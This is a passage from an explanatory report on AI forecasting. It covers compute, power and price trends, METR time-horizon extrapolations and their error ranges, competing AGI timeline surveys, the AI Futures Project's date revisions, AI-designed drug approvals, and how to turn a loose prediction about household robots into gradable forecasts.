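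Supplying enough power to a single site is harder. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's calculation that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. The largest data centres were approaching one gigawatt in November 2026. Companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale centre, so they would have to start building most of that capacity by 2028. They could also spread a training run over several sites.

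The price of a *fixed capability* is what customers pay for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that this price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so they had the shortest track record. Even a ninefold fall every year would divide the price by 3.5 billion in a decade. Better chips would account for only a 54-fold reduction over the decade, and the rest would have to come from better methods, smaller models and lower profit margins.

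*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Progress may have sped up since. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026). Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a chip shortage could slow this trend as well.

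The table extends each rate for ten years to show how widely the results vary. For data centres, it uses the tenfold rise in five years.

| Trend | Yearly change | Range | After ten years | Likeliest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | 4 to 6 | 10 million-fold | Money, then chips |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 33,000-fold | Computing power for experiments |
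| Price of a fixed capability | 50-fold fall | 9 to 900 | Too large to mean anything | Cost of chips and electricity |
| US data-centre power | 1.6-fold | Not given | 100-fold | Power stations and grid connections |

Epoch AI projected compute and power only to 2030, and the researchers who measured prices and efficiency did not project them. These sources agree that no single shortage has to stop growth before 2030. They agree much less about the years after 2027, when longer training runs and a rising share of the world's chips will both add less to growth. Epoch AI produced most of the figures, so their consistency is not independent confirmation.

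### Seven months or four

Capability trends are even more sensitive to the assumed rate. METR's early data suggested that AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and several later estimates are closer to four. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the forecasts for February 2036 are:

- **Doubling every seven months:** 17 doublings, or about 870 years of full-time human work
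- **Doubling every four months:** 30 doublings, or about 6.4 million years

The second ten-year answer is about 7,400 times the first. The same two rates give answers that differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and six after two. METR could not check either ten-year figure, because no one could time a person doing a task that long.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, measured a doubling time of about 210 days over METR's whole record at the time, but 135 days for 2025 alone. Extending the two rates for ten years gives forecasts that differ by a factor of about 800.

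The faster rate may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace, about tenfold a year, to companies spending a rapidly growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. That share can't keep multiplying once it is large, so the author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's tasks became too easy for the best systems before anyone could use them to check that forecast.

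Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors seems to offer a way to put a range around these numbers. METR's record starts in 2019, which gives about seven yearly changes. At 207 days per doubling, the drift is 1.22 a year on the logarithmic scale. Their rule of thumb linking volatility to the rate of improvement then gives a K of about 0.95. The typical error of a ten-year forecast is

0.95 × √(10 + 100/7) = 4.7

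or a factor of about 107 in either direction. In time, this is slightly less than four years. For a one-year forecast from the data available in early 2025, the typical error is a factor of about 2.8, and the forecast for Opus 4.6 was too low by 3.8. So the formula survives its first check quite well.

The four-year figure is still unreliable. K came from a rule that Farmer and Lafond fitted to much slower technologies, because seven changes are too few to measure it well. Starting in 2024, when growth sped up, would leave only two changes. The formula also accounts for errors in estimating a steady drift, but the main worry about AI is that the drift has changed and may change again, and seven years of data are too few to show how often that happens.

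The series also differ because a cost can rise after a bad year, whereas METR's trend follows the best system so far and so cannot fall. Several models released in one year may also share the same chips and methods, so treating each as a separate observation would make the trend look better established than it is. Nobody has tested the correction for autocorrelation on benchmark scores that approach a ceiling.

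### When AI might match people at most work

Four groups have published forecasts of very general AI, but they asked slightly different questions. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do.

| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
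| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

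The AI Impacts figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, when its answers were already more than 18 months old. The organisation invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies. Researchers at the top AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

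The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 2042 date is for machines outperforming people at every task. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the central answer was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so this gap is puzzling, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it. It is more than twice the gap between the AI Futures Project's date and LEAP's.

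LEAP's 2050 date for AGI applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. If they do agree, there is an even chance that it happens by 2050, so these answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050 overall, and an even chance only some years later. The superforecasters' conditional date was 2047.

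LEAP also asks panellists to predict what other panellists will say in a vote. Somebody might think AGI will arrive in 2035 but expect colleagues to argue about it for another decade. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the use of these questions. One commenter replied that they can encourage honesty, because people need not admit to an unpopular view of their own.

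Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the source of the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's standard is AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that met the first standard would almost certainly meet the second, so the two groups' forecasts for much the same event are decades apart.

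The forecasters disagree mainly about what will happen once AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to improve AI so quickly that other office work will soon be automated too. Someone could accept their date for automated research but expect everything else to be automated much later, either because they think research will run short of computing power or because they think other occupations need skills that are hard to learn from data.

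### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project explains its methods in more detail than the other groups, so its forecasts are easier to analyze. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the *automated coder* milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought a system would need to reach this milestone from three years to one.

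In August, AI Futures Project added a method that uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028 for the automated coder.

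The result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study, while an Anthropic staff survey had an average of 4. With everything else the same:

- **Starting at 1.04:** 8.9 doublings, or April 2030
- **Starting at 4:** 2.7 doublings, or September 2027

The group also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo saw this agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views without realising it.

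Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Lifland's median forecast for AI that can replace researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group's new extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on information from Anthropic, so they are not independent either.

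That makes the quality of METR's evidence very important. METR notes that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the doubling may apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade. METR also said that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

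Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would have been without AI, but the pace of progress had only doubled. The staff may have overestimated their productivity, or they may have worked faster but still had to wait for experiments to finish. Either way, a forecaster who put the 12-fold figure straight into the uplift formula would get a date that is much too early.

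Other forecasters who read the same report were more cautious about 2027. One of them, thezvi, estimates a somewhat less than 50 percent chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive that year. Another, Naam, doubts the underlying trends because the OpenAI and Google figures suggest much slower progress on ordinary research jobs.

Past forecasting errors suggest earlier dates than the panels chose. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. However, a bias over 18 months is weak evidence about forecasts for 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, concluded that none was especially reliable, although all had moved their dates closer.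 A forecast of 2027 can be checked soon. The AI Futures Project will have been wrong if the companies keep developing AI at full speed and still need their human researchers at the end of 2028.

### Automated research, new medicines and household robots

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Automated research needs unusually little besides the technology itself. The company that develops the system is also its first user, so it doesn't have to persuade customers or set up operations in every city. The company still needs computing power for experiments, a way to tell good results from bad ones, and enough trust in the system to let it work on its own successor.

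AI progress also depends on companies and governments allowing the work to continue. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown. If one happens, nobody will be able to judge their accuracy. A forecast of what will actually happen in 2027 therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance of a slowdown.

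New medicines must meet far more conditions. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. Before approval, a drug must pass three phases of trials in people, which test whether it is safe, whether it seems to work, and whether it works in a large group. The trade association BIO and its partners studied trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that 7.9 percent of drugs that entered the first phase won approval in the United States. Those that succeeded took an average of 10.5 years.

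A drug that enters its first human trial in late 2026 would typically win approval in 2037, if it succeeds. Most of the new drugs that doctors will be able to prescribe in 2036 are probably in trials already, whatever AI designs in the meantime. Drug approvals are easier to forecast than most applications because forecasters can count the drugs in each trial phase and apply past success rates.

Early results for AI-designed drugs are encouraging but limited. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent had passed the first phase, well above the industry's average. In the second phase, about 40 percent of a small sample had passed, a rate they considered similar to that of other drugs. If both rates held and the later stages followed BIO's averages, about 18 percent of AI-designed drugs would win approval. That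 would more than double the usual rate, but the trials would take just as long. Owen also expects that in pharmaceuticals, AI's practical effects will lag further behind its capabilities than in software.

The adoption of household robots depends on both engineering and economics. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that companies would ship about 1.4 million humanoid robots in 2035, in a market worth $38 billion, or about $27,000 per robot. The forecast includes robots for factories, but even if all 1.4 million went to American homes, only about 1 percent of households would get one that year.

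A robot that can fold a shirt in a demonstration still has to work safely around children, pets and stairs, and it needs somebody to repair it. Reliability matters more than it does for a chatbot, because a mistake can break a glass or hurt someone. A robot that does 30 chores a day and succeeds 99 percent of the time will fail about twice a week. It must also be worth the money. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs about as much as hiring a cleaner for two hours a week at $40 an hour, before repairs and electricity.

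Early evidence suggests that capability is still the first obstacle for home robots. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of being able to fold laundry by 2022, but it took longer. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO home robot in October 2025, it planned to have staff remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. As with driverless taxis, remote help could let a company start selling its product before it is fully independent. But customers would have to let a stranger see inside their homes, and the company would have to pay that person.

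### Turning a loose prediction into three forecasts

"Robots will do the housework by 2036" is almost impossible to grade. One reader might accept a laboratory demonstration, while another might wait until most households owned a robot. The prediction also gives no probability. A forecaster could split it into three forecasts, each with its own deadline.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Test |
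|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: a robot on sale can do ordinary chores alone | End of 2032 | 60% | An independent laboratory tries ten listed chores, including laundry and dishes, in 20 homes new to the robot. It completes at least 95% without remote help, damage or injury. |
| Cost: a household can afford it | End of 2034 | 40% | A robot that has passed the capability test costs no more than $5,000 a year in 2026 dollars, including repairs and subscriptions. |
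| Adoption: many households use it | End of 2036 | 5% | In a national survey, at least 10% of US households say that such a robot did chores for them in the past week. |

The probabilities are rough judgments on which forecasters could reasonably differ, but they have to be consistent with each other. A robot can pass the cost test only if one has passed the capability test, so the second probability can't be much higher than the first unless the extra two years make a large difference. Adoption by 10 percent of American households is much less likely because that is about 13 million homes, more than nine times the number of humanoid robots that Goldman Sachs expected companies to ship worldwide in 2035.

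If a robot passes the laboratory test in 2031 but still costs $15,000 a year in 2036, the capability forecast will have come true and the other two will have failed. A grader could score all three and would know that the forecaster had been too optimistic about price.
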